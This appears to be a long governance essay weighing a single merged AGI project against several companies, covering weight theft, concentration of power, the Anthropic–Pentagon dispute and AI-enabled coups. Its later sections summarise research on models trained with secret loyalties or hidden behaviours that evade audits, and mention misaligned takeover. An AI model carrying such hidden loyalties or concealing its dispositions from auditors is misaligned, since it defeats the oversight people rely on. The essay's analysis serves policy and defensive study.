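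Criminals can choose their victim, so they can target the weakest company. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance of losing its model weights to criminals in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one company loses them is then 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If a merged project attracted enough attacks to raise its own chance of theft to 20%, twice that of any one company, the overall risk would still fall by about half.

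The calculation is different for a major power. An intelligence service good enough to break into one well-defended company can probably break into the others, so the five chances are no longer independent. The risk that it steals a model from at least one company may then be much closer to 10% than to 41%. In that case, a merger that doubled the risk at the one remaining target would raise the overall risk of theft.

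Hadshar and Davidson reach the same ranking with a simpler argument. Better security stops less capable thieves first. China is among the most capable, and the race would give it more reason than anyone else to keep trying. They therefore think a merger is more likely to limit the spread of dangerous models than to stop China from stealing them.

Even against criminals, the protection lasts only until somebody publishes a model that can do the same things, which Chinese developers may do within a year. To make it last longer, the project's government would have to persuade other developers not to publish such models, or prevent them from doing so.

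### The same security for several companies

Governments could also try to improve the weakest company's security without merging the companies. Hadshar and Davidson think the US government will be able and willing to provide strong security for several developers or to require it of them, partly to keep the weights from China. Companies could make so much money from AI that they might meet even a very demanding standard to stay in business. Research could also make good security cheaper. A common rule would answer part of DePue's complaint, because a company that slowed down to protect its models would know that its American rivals had to do the same.

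In Belfield's account of how such a rule might develop, companies would at first only tell the government how they protect their training runs and weights. As AI became more dangerous, the government would turn good practice into fixed, stricter standards. It could enforce them by controlling who may gather large numbers of advanced chips, which are needed to train a frontier model. Belfield still expects his allied project to be more secure in the end, because it would concentrate the largest training runs in heavily guarded facilities. Rival companies might be able to share such facilities, but they would have to trust the operator with their secrets.

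A security mandate that brought every company to SL3 would stop most criminals whether or not the companies merged. The security case for a merger would then lose its most convincing part and depend on stopping major powers, where a merger's effect is least certain. Supporters of a merger can reply that only a single project could reach SL5, since the security services may not have enough experts to protect five companies at that level. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects, but they say they are not security experts and list this among the ways their judgement against centralisation could be wrong.

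### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in a conference room at its San Francisco offices. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

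Many people thought the OpenAI case involved spying. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, wrote that OpenAI had discovered a spy, and the director of national intelligence said the case had implications for national security. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that a judge refused the engineer bail on 19 October after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. According to the Indian Express, this royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia.

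By late November the suspicion of espionage had weakened considerably. Prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors still say that investigators found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove "illusory". The trial is set for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

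Whatever the court decides, somebody got a recording device into a room where, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, the company discussed technical research and business strategy. A merged project under the US government would probably have made that harder by vetting its staff and guarding its meeting rooms more closely. It might have employed few foreign nationals, but a rule against them would turn away many honest researchers and would not stop a disloyal citizen.

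Most of the precautions that might have prevented this incident do not require a merger. According to the criminal complaint, the room had no camera when somebody planted the device, and footage from elsewhere in the offices showed the engineer near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI put a camera in the room after finding the device. A regulator could require every developer to adopt cameras, vetting and tighter limits on access to information.

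If a listening device did get into a merged project's meeting room, it could do more damage than one at OpenAI. It could pick up discussions about the work of every leading developer in the West, rather than only what one company's executives knew.

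## How a single project would concentrate power

The main objection to a single project is that its leaders could make decisions nobody else could stop. Power becomes concentrated when the ability to decide outcomes despite resistance shifts to fewer independent actors. One way to test for this is to count the independent actors who could block a particular decision or refuse to take part in it. Actors are independent if the decision-maker cannot dismiss them, give them orders or ruin them for refusing.

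A company that refuses to build a surveillance system has less power to stop it than a court that can block it by forbidding it. If another company takes the contract, the refusal changes only who builds the system.

A merger of AI developers would concentrate power to the extent that it removed people who could have said no. Market concentration, administrative centralisation and a strong state don't necessarily do this. When a few companies make most of the sales, a regulator can still cap a monopolist's prices and a court can break it up. When decisions move from branch offices to headquarters, the same courts and legislature can still overrule them. When a state collects taxes and enforces its laws effectively, its government can still lose a lawsuit or an election. Removing people who can say no isn't always bad. For example, a decision to stop a dangerous training run goes better when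 fewer people can block it.

### How a merger removes checks

Hadshar and Davidson, in their note for Forethought, describe three mechanisms. The most direct is the loss of Western rivals. A merged project would have more computing power and talent than any of the companies it replaced, and would no longer face the outsiders best able to catch it misbehaving. For example, it takes technical skill to detect that a model subtly slants its advice in its developer's favour. A competitor has that skill and a commercial reason to publish what it finds, though it can test only the models it can access, not those a company uses internally. Any competition among the companies to be safer would also end.

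A merger would also leave everyone else with weaker AI. Competing companies have to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. A single project could keep its best model for itself and sell an older one at a high price. Hadshar and Davidson expect access to future systems to matter much more than access to chatbots does now, because those systems could let people do things on a scale humans never could before. A newspaper or a city government without such a system could do little to resist an organisation that had one. The project could also justify restricting access on security grounds, since fewer copies of the weights are easier to guard.

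The third mechanism is closer integration with the government. Officials have limited time and there is only one president, so the US government can work more closely with one project than with five. The project gains resources unrelated to AI, and the project and the government stop being independent checks on each other.

Some of this concentration of power happens even with several companies. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, commissioned a committee called Project Meridian to recommend military technologies. One of its leaders is Elon Musk, whose company develops AI. A federal judge called the committee's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, but has not yet decided whether the committee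 broke transparency law.

A single project could have rules against all this, such as a duty to sell access widely, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that they would hold. A company that stops selling access usually loses customers to its rivals. A single project would have no rivals, so the rule would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". Hadshar and Davidson would worry about the concentration even if the project's leaders behaved well, because humanity would probably explore fewer kinds of future if fewer people could influence the future.

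### From a lead of months to a decisive strategic advantage

MacAskill, in Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. Its holder could overrule all its rivals combined. A lead of a few months is far too small for that today, but automated AI research could turn the same lead into a much larger advantage.

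If an AI can do the work of a leading company's researchers, its developer can run many copies of it at once. The copies design a better AI, which does research faster and designs a still better one. The leading developer reaches this point before its rival, so for a while only its research speeds up.

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Two developers each double the capability of their AI every twelve months, and one is six months behind. The leader then automates its research and starts doubling every two months. We set the capability of the leader's AI at that moment to 1, and assume that the follower can automate its own research when its AI reaches the same level.

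| Months after the leader automates | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.4 times |
| 6, when the follower reaches the leader's starting level | 8 | 1 | 8 times |
| 12, if the follower automated at month 6 | 64 | 8 | 8 times |
| 12, if the follower could not automate | 64 | 1.4 | 45 times |

If the follower automates on schedule, it stays six months behind, but that lag grows from half a doubling to three doublings. The last row shows the result if the follower never speeds up, perhaps because it lacks computing power or the leader has sabotaged it.

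Merging the American developers would widen the leader's lead, because its nearest competitor would then be a Chinese developer, up to a year behind by Amodei's estimate. On the assumptions of the example, a two-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival by the time the rival automates, while a twelve-month lead makes it 64 times as capable.

The example also assumes that the fast growth continues. Some experiments take a fixed amount of time however clever the researchers are, and research may need more chips than anyone can make. Either limit could slow the leader and let the follower catch up. A developer with 64 times the capability also wouldn't have 64 times the power, because it would still have to build the weapons it designed.

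Hadshar and Davidson are very concerned about this route to dominance, which is open to the leader among several companies as well as to a monopolist. They think outside oversight and forced sharing of models could make such dominance very unlikely if governments implemented them well. Governments would have to impose these measures while the lead was still small.

### The first project as a world government

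MacAskill argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. His argument has five steps.

1. Alignment works, so the first AGI follows the principles its developers give it.
2. The project has to choose those principles. The obvious choice is to give its governing board the last word wherever they are unclear or need changing. The board then controls the AGI and the systems it goes on to build.
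3. If AI improves fast enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence.
4. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, unless others check it quickly.
5. For a time, therefore, the project alone determines what happens to the world.

MacAskill imagines a project that automates at least 99% of the economy, rapidly builds an army, disarms every other military power without bloodshed and prevents anyone else from developing superintelligence. He calls this speculative but plausible. The project might give its power back, for instance by publishing the model, but nobody could force it to.

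How likely a single project is to concentrate power depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. MacAskill thinks the evidence does not rule out progress that is very fast, sustained and concentrated in one place.

How much power a single project would concentrate also depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A government project has no such authority above it. Other countries might still get access to the model by threatening war or by withholding components needed to make chips. This would be harder against a consortium of governments, because the consortium could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer potential enemies among the countries left out.

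Each step from a company to a nation to an alliance makes the project harder for outsiders to stop. MacAskill still prefers an alliance if a world government is a serious possibility, because the other members could oppose a government that became authoritarian. Members' vetoes would have to be strong enough to replace those of outsiders, which is doubtful because his design gives the United States a majority of votes.

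The argument applies to whichever project comes first, even if it wins a race between many. A merger makes concentrated power more likely by removing the winner's closest competitors, who have the best chance of checking it before its advantage becomes decisive. The prospect of a world government could itself also be dangerous. MacAskill warns that countries left out of the project would be more likely to steal its weights, cut corners on safety or attack it.

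### Yudkowsky's single veto point

Yudkowsky also expects control to end up in one place, but he argues that the first AGI's operators will have to control everyone else's use of AGI because their own AGI is weak, whereas MacAskill argues that the first AGI gives its owners power because it soon becomes so strong.

He expects the developers of the first safe AGI to restrict how it can modify itself and to give up much of its capability so they can understand what it is doing. Even then, they can barely run it safely, and only under constant supervision. Such an AGI could not defend itself against an unrestrained superintelligence, so its operators cannot allow anyone else to create one, whether deliberately or by removing too many safeguards.

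To prevent that, they would have to monitor every other AGI project extremely closely. If they wanted more done with AGI, it would be simpler and safer to give the extra tasks to the original system than to let a second project try. Everything that requires AGI would then have "a single effective veto point". Yudkowsky thinks this would also be true in a less extreme case where several groups had AGI, because a central authority would still have to watch them all and be able to stop them.

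That authority could forbid much more than weapons. It could stop people from enhancing their intelligence or copying their minds into computers. Yudkowsky feared that operators with the wrong values could permanently destroy most of the future's potential value.

If he is right, keeping several companies in the race doesn't prevent the concentration of power, because one of them will still get the veto. A critic of the single project therefore has to reject one of his premises. The most doubtful is that safe AGI systems could not defend against a dangerous one. Several safe systems that together had most of the world's computing power might be able to contain a dangerous one that none could contain alone. Nobody has built such systems, so there is little evidence for either view.

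### One holder or a few

Defenders of a single project can reply that a handful of companies already hold this power. Only six signed the accord with the Trump administration, and one of those, Nvidia, mainly designs chips. They can add that a merger would replace a few unelected holders of power with one that a government could at least supervise.

These companies already decide who may use their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which provided its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

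Hadshar and Davidson accept part of this reply, agreeing that a merger adds less to the concentration of power the more concentrated power would be anyway. They reject the stronger claim that rising costs will eventually leave only one developer. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. For example, if training costs each developer $100 billion and total revenue is $250 billion, each would take in $125 billion. This assumes that competition leaves total revenue unchanged, but competition usually lowers prices, so AGI would probably have to earn rather more than twice its training cost to support two developers.

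Five companies are a better check on power than one only if they can act independently. All the American developers operate under the same government, and one of them refused its demands in February 2026.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could neither see nor control how the military used the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses".

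Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who could set limits on the military than about what it should do.

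On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that he had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

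Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. Amodei reportedly told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several technology trade associations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

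Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. The court also held that the law at issue covers the risk of sabotage by an adversary, and that Anthropic did not fit that description.

A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the second law did not require malicious intent, while the dissenting judge thought it did. The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It also found that the Pentagon had acted because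 Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

The Pentagon can therefore still make contractors remove Claude from their work for it, while the California injunction prevents the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He points out that the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

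### What the refusal achieved

Opponents of a single project can argue that only a separate company could have resisted the government as Anthropic did. Anthropic refused in public, sued the government and won one of its two cases. It also kept some bargaining power, because the government still wanted its models. On 4 March, the day Anthropic was formally designated a risk, the Pentagon official handling the negotiations wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". News reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. If Anthropic's researchers had refused from inside a merged government project, their superiors could have given the task to someone else, and secrecy rules might have kept the public from hearing of the refusal.

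Defenders of a single project can answer that the refusal blocked nothing, since the Pentagon had a replacement the same day. When one willing supplier is enough, the government gets what it wants unless every company refuses, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. If each of five companies independently has an 80% chance of refusing an improper demand, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A single independent project with the same chance of refusing would block the demand 80% of the time.

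That calculation favours a single project only if the project is independent of the government, and then it would have the veto that Hegseth objected to. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier critical to military missions creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

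The Pentagon was concerned because, one of its officials declared, Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its usage limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond those limits.

The complaint about a supplier's veto would be much stronger against a sole supplier. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic, and the California court agreed that it was free to choose another vendor. A military that depended on a single independent AGI project would have no alternative supplier, and the people who could refuse it would be unelected.

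A government would probably not leave a single AGI project independent for long. Hegseth threatened both to exclude Anthropic and to compel it. He could exclude the company because he had other vendors. If there had been only one source of AGI, excluding it would have meant going without, so compelling it would have been the obvious choice. A single project would thus tend either to give its leaders a veto over the government or to leave nobody outside the government able to refuse it.

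Separate companies may also find it harder to refuse government demands after the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the ruling allows more aggressive action against contractors the government dislikes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) says the government could now use the supply chain law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

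Anthropic claims that its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reported that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, so it could evidently bear the loss. A smaller developer that depended on government contracts might have had to give in, and a company in that position adds little to the number of actors able to refuse.

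## How insiders could use the project to seize power

A power grab occurs when one person or a small group takes control of a state or the world without lawful authority. Power can become very concentrated without a power grab. For example, a legislature might create a single AGI project that outgrows every rival, perhaps even gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Its leaders' dominance is lawful as long as courts can overrule them and voters or their representatives can remove them. It becomes a power grab when they use the project to escape those controls. The boundary is often blurred, since many dictators first held office lawfully and then extended their rule gradually by emergency decree.

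In a power grab, unlike a misaligned takeover, the AI does what the plotters want. Progress on alignment therefore does little to prevent a power grab and might make one easier, because plotters need AI they can rely on. An attempted power grab could also turn into a misaligned takeover. Plotters who use an AI to seize a government can't ask many people to supervise it without revealing the plot, so they are less likely to notice if the AI has goals of its own.

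### The people a ruler needs

Every ruler has needed other people to carry weapons, collect taxes and keep the country running, and those people can refuse. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a German nationalist, took Berlin with the help of mutinous troops. Civil servants would not carry out his orders, workers held a general strike, and he gave up within a week. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but their troops never stormed the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days.

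This check often fails, and many coups have succeeded because enough soldiers obeyed. But anyone who wants to seize a state must still win over many people, or at least keep them passive, and any of them may reveal the plot.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation in a coup, so that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. The three risk factors they identify are AI systems that are openly loyal to a few leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most advanced capabilities. A single project affects each factor differently.

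An AI could also refuse unlawful orders if its developers trained it to and the training worked. A government staffed by such AIs might be harder to usurp than one staffed by people who fear for their jobs. However, whoever controls the training could remove the refusal from every copy at once, whereas a plotter has to persuade human soldiers one unit at a time.

### AI that obeys a few leaders

The first route is for a head of government or a general to replace staff with AI systems that follow his instructions and aren't required to put the law above him. He can do this without deceiving anyone. When he then gives an unlawful order, the officials who could have objected are no longer there.

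Governments are still a long way from this. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes ways to protect government AI from tampering, reports that over 60% of American federal employees use AI daily. They use it to help with their work, and they can still refuse to do that work. The danger grows as AI takes over whole jobs, above all in the armed forces and the police.

A single project makes only part of this risk worse. The government decides which jobs to give to AI and whose orders the AI must follow, and it could decide badly with five suppliers as easily as with one. The military still had AI after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. A law requiring all military AI to reject unlawful orders would probably help more than a second developer.

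The number of developers matters more for catching and correcting an open loyalty. Kwon and colleagues suggest in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with loyalties that a developer admits to, for example in a published description of how its model should behave. A single closed project would weaken market pressure, because customers could not go elsewhere, and public scrutiny, because the public would see little of how its models worked. Governance would remain, but it would help little if the AI obeyed the people governing the project.

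### Secret loyalties

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this. Such loyalties range from narrow, where the model does one fixed thing in one fixed situation, to broad, where it constantly judges for itself when and how to help that actor.

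A broad loyalty would be far more useful to someone planning a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup for the people who built them. The government that bought the robots and the officers in charge of them would both believe that the robots obeyed the government.

In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson think secret loyalties would probably be easier to install undetected in a single project, because fewer independent people would have the technical expertise to expose them. Engineers who might have exposed a rival company would instead be colleagues of the people installing the loyalties, bound by the same secrecy rules and dependent on the same managers.

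A junior engineer or a foreign intelligence service might also try to secretly make the AI loyal to themselves. A single project could prevent this better than several projects could, if it were better guarded. *AI Integrity* recommends strict limits on who can reach the systems used to build AI, logs that nobody can alter, and programmes to detect disloyal staff. These precautions work when honest managers are watching a dishonest employee, but much less well against the managers themselves. Because the managers choose who reads the logs, a closed project with excellent security could still be poorly protected against its own leaders.

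The same document calls for the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where developers and national security agencies would exchange information about threats. Several companies could use it to warn one another. A single project could report its findings to the government but would have no other developers to exchange information with.

### What audits can find

Researchers have begun to test whether auditors can find a hidden disposition, but so far only in models much weaker than the ones that worry them. In the broadest of these tests, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would seldom admit to. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The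 agent succeeded if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best additional tool. On the models that the researchers had trained most effectively to keep their secret, it averaged only about 22% across all tools, and no tool worked much better than conversation. Tools that examine a model's internal workings helped with some models, but overall they did worse than the best tools that used only what the model wrote.

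These figures could understate or overstate how well future audits will work. The agent ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents may make better use of the tools. But they trained each behaviour into its model separately and deliberately, which may leave clearer traces than a disposition that developed more diffusely. Their main results also come from variants of a single underlying model.

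A test aimed specifically at secret loyalties had a worse result. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only talk to small open models discovered nothing unless they already knew whom a model favoured. Checking the training data did raise suspicion, but they warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade that check too. They did not test audits of a model's internal workings.

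Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* is more confident, judging that audits of this kind could probably catch a secret loyalty today. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Lamerton and Roger studied a narrow loyalty that showed itself only in particular circumstances, which gave an auditor few chances to see it. A loyalty broad enough to help with a coup would have to influence the model in many situations, giving auditors more chances. Forethought adds that this could change as models become better at keeping secrets, and a model able to run a coup would presumably be good at that.

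Auditors looking for hidden loyalties in an AI do better when they know whom to suspect. A single project helps with this, because few people could both plant a loyalty and benefit from it, mainly the project's leaders and the heads of the government behind it. However, auditors also need the training data, which those same people control. An audit gives little protection against the leaders if they can limit it, delay it or staff it with their own appointees, however good its tools are.

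Nobody has shown that a deployed system has a secret loyalty of the dangerous kind. Kwon and colleagues report that one deployed frontier model systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That is troubling in a product used by the public, but a secret loyalty is intentional by definition, and this behavior does not show that anyone intended it.

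### Exclusive access to the best AI

The remaining risk factor that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe is that only a few people may be able to use the most advanced AI. It could give them better help with strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking than anyone else could get. They could run many copies of it to do the work of a large, expert staff, without having to corrupt the AI that everyone else uses or recruit anyone who might report them.

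Leaders' exclusive access to the best systems is the risk factor that a single project most clearly worsens, as Hadshar and Davidson point out, because no Western competitor would push the project to sell those systems. Leaders of separate companies also have exclusive access to new models while their companies use them internally before release. But a company that waits too long to release a model loses sales, and its rivals' leaders will soon have something comparable.

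Limiting access to the model weights makes theft less likely, but it also reduces the number of people who could notice someone using the model for a plot. A project could give more people access to records of how the model is used than to the weights themselves, but a government that fears spies will be reluctant to do so.

As well as clever AI, a coup needs force and some appearance of authority. The head of an AI company has neither, while a president or defence minister has both but depends on a supplier for the best models. People in separate organisations would therefore have to conspire, and each would risk being exposed by the other. In a single project closely tied to the government, the same small group might control both the AI and the army.

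### Several projects, several possible usurpers

Defenders of a single project can argue that keeping several companies in business increases the number of leaders who could attempt a coup, and that one group is easier to watch than five.

Some made-up numbers show what this argument depends on. Suppose a single project has a 10% chance of ever making an attempt to seize power, and an attempt has a 50% chance of success. The chance of a successful power grab is then 5%. With five projects, each with an independent 10% chance of making an attempt, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If the chance of success stays at 50%, the chance of a successful power grab rises to about 20%, four times as high as with one project.

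Five projects are safer than one only if rivals reduce an attempt's chance of success to below about 12% (5% divided by 41%). This calculation counts multiple attempts as one. If each attempt instead has its own chance of success, the threshold falls to about 10%.

| Illustrative case | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of success | Chance of a power grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 10% | 50% | 5% |
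| Five projects, rivals make no difference | 41% | 50% | 20% |
| Five projects, rivals obstruct an attempt | 41% | 12% | 5% |
| Five projects, rivals obstruct and deter | 23% | 20% | 4.5% |

Rivals would therefore have to make a plot about four times less likely to succeed, and they might manage it. If five developers supply the government, one developer's disloyal systems would make up only part of the AI in the army and the ministries, and the rest could resist them. The other companies could also lend the government AI nearly as good as the plotters' own. Having to fool or defeat four other well-equipped organisations would make a plot much harder.

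This assumes that the rivals are close behind. If automated research has put the leader far ahead, four rivals may be little better than none, and any of the five companies could still become that leader. Rivals also have to notice the plot in time, and they might decide to join the winner. So having several projects probably makes a successful coup less likely if AI progress is slow, but may make it more likely if progress suddenly accelerates.

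The table's last row accounts for the fact that people are less likely to attempt a coup they expect to fail, which the simple calculation leaves out. If having rivals halves each project's chance of making an attempt, from 10% to 5%, the chance of at least one attempt across the five projects is about 23%. Rivals then only need to bring an attempt's chance of success below 22% for five projects to be safer than one. At 20%, the five are slightly safer.

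The assumption of equal temptation is also doubtful, because the leaders of a larger, merged project would have more to gain from an attempt and fewer people to stop them. The 10% and the 50% could both be higher for the merged project than for a company. Assuming that the companies decide independently inflates the 41%, because leaders who face the same pressures and chance of success may all be tempted or all hold back.

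The most important omission from this argument is the government. Having more companies multiplies the opportunities for plots that start inside companies, but not for plots that start in government. A president who wanted to stay in office unlawfully could try to use AI whether there was one developer or five. People at separate companies might raise the alarm or refuse to help, though this is an imperfect obstacle because he may need only one willing supplier. In a merged national project, the leaders would already work for the government, and he could dismiss those who resisted.

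### Choosing leaders who would not do it

Another reply accepts that the project's leaders could seize power and proposes choosing leaders who would not want to. Yudkowsky's requirements of trustworthy command and commitment to the common good are meant to ensure this. With several companies, nobody makes such a choice, because founders and investors decide who runs each one. A single project would at least give somebody a chance to ask whether its leaders were fit for the job.

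If the selection worked, it would matter more than anything rivals could do. In the example above, suppose careful selection reduced the single project's chance of making an attempt from 10% to 2%. The danger would fall to 1%, and five companies without such selection could match that only if an attempt's chance of success were below about 2.5%.

MIRI did not intend these leaders to govern the world. In its 2017 strategy, quoted in the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's text, MIRI warned that anyone who rushed to impose one conception of the best possible future would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Under MIRI's plan, a good leader would use the most powerful technology in the world only to end the immediate danger, and then leave the larger questions to others. Besides good intentions, the leader would need the restraint not to use the technology for the next emergency, which may seem just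 as urgent.

Leaders also leave, fall ill or die, so the project will need successors. If the selectors choose well nine times out of ten, the chance that at least one of four successive leaders is unsuitable is 1 − 0.9^4, or about one in three. Turnover matters less if the project completes its task within a year or two, but Yudkowsky expected its operators to go on preventing everyone else from building unsafe AGI, a job with no obvious end date. Outsiders could correct a bad appointment if they had the power to remove the leader, but none of his levels of trustworthy command requires them to have it.

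The state could also replace the project's leaders. Even if careful researchers founded the project, a government that came to see it as decisive for national security could put its own people in charge, and the founders' good character would no longer protect anyone. The Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic suggests how readily a government might do this. The founders could prevent it only by becoming strong enough to defy their own government, which would itself be much like a power grab.

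The post would also attract people who want power. Suppose that one in five candidates wants it for that reason, and that the selectors reject 80% of these candidates but also 20% of the honest ones. About 6% of those who pass will be power-seekers. If the post becomes so powerful that half of the candidates are power-seekers, they will make up 20% of those who pass, even if the selectors are just as accurate. Ambitious people would also try to become selectors or to influence them.

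Supporters of careful selection can point out that every powerful institution faces this problem, and that armies with nuclear weapons have mostly found commanders who did not turn on their governments. But those commanders have also depended on thousands of subordinates who could refuse an order, and on other branches of the armed forces that they did not control. A single project with AI that could replace those subordinates would have to rely on selection without that check.

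## What would make such a project legitimate

Even if carefully selected, honest and capable people ran a single AGI project, others could still ask what gave those people the right to decide for everyone. This objection would apply even to a project that never abused its power and had excellent judgement.

### The right to rule and the belief in it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) separates two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has. A dictator can be popular without having the right to rule, and a court can have the right to decide a case even if most of the public thinks it doesn't.

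Public belief in the project's legitimacy matters in practice, because an institution that people reject may have to rely on force. Whose belief counts is less obvious. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that what counts as legitimate depends on how the communities that must accept an institution's authority interact with wider social norms. American voters, allied governments and the Chinese public could judge the same AGI project by different standards. If the project had AI that was very good at persuading people, it could win approval whatever its merits, so belief would be a poor guide to whether it had the right to rule.

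The right itself could have several sources. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished "input" legitimacy, which comes from the participation and consent of the governed, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems well. Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy, based on the quality of the procedures in between, such as openness and a fair hearing for objections. A central bank draws on all three. Voters don't choose its governors, but an elected legislature created it, it publishes the reasons for its decisions, and people judge it by the inflation rate.

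A closed private project's legitimacy depends almost entirely on its results. Outsiders did not choose its leaders and cannot see its procedures, so it justifies itself by claiming it will prevent a disaster. But it needs the right to act at the start, before anyone knows the results.

The right to rule also requires more than being correct most of the time. In Buchanan and Keohane's account, people subject to a legitimate institution have a reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they dislike a particular rule. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has such a reason. Someone who follows the AGI project's instructions only when they independently agree with them is treating the project as an adviser.

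### The argument from political authority

The objection has three premises:

1. Whoever settles everyone's future exercises political authority.
2. Political authority requires authorisation by the people subject to it and accountability to them.
3. A lone closed project has neither.

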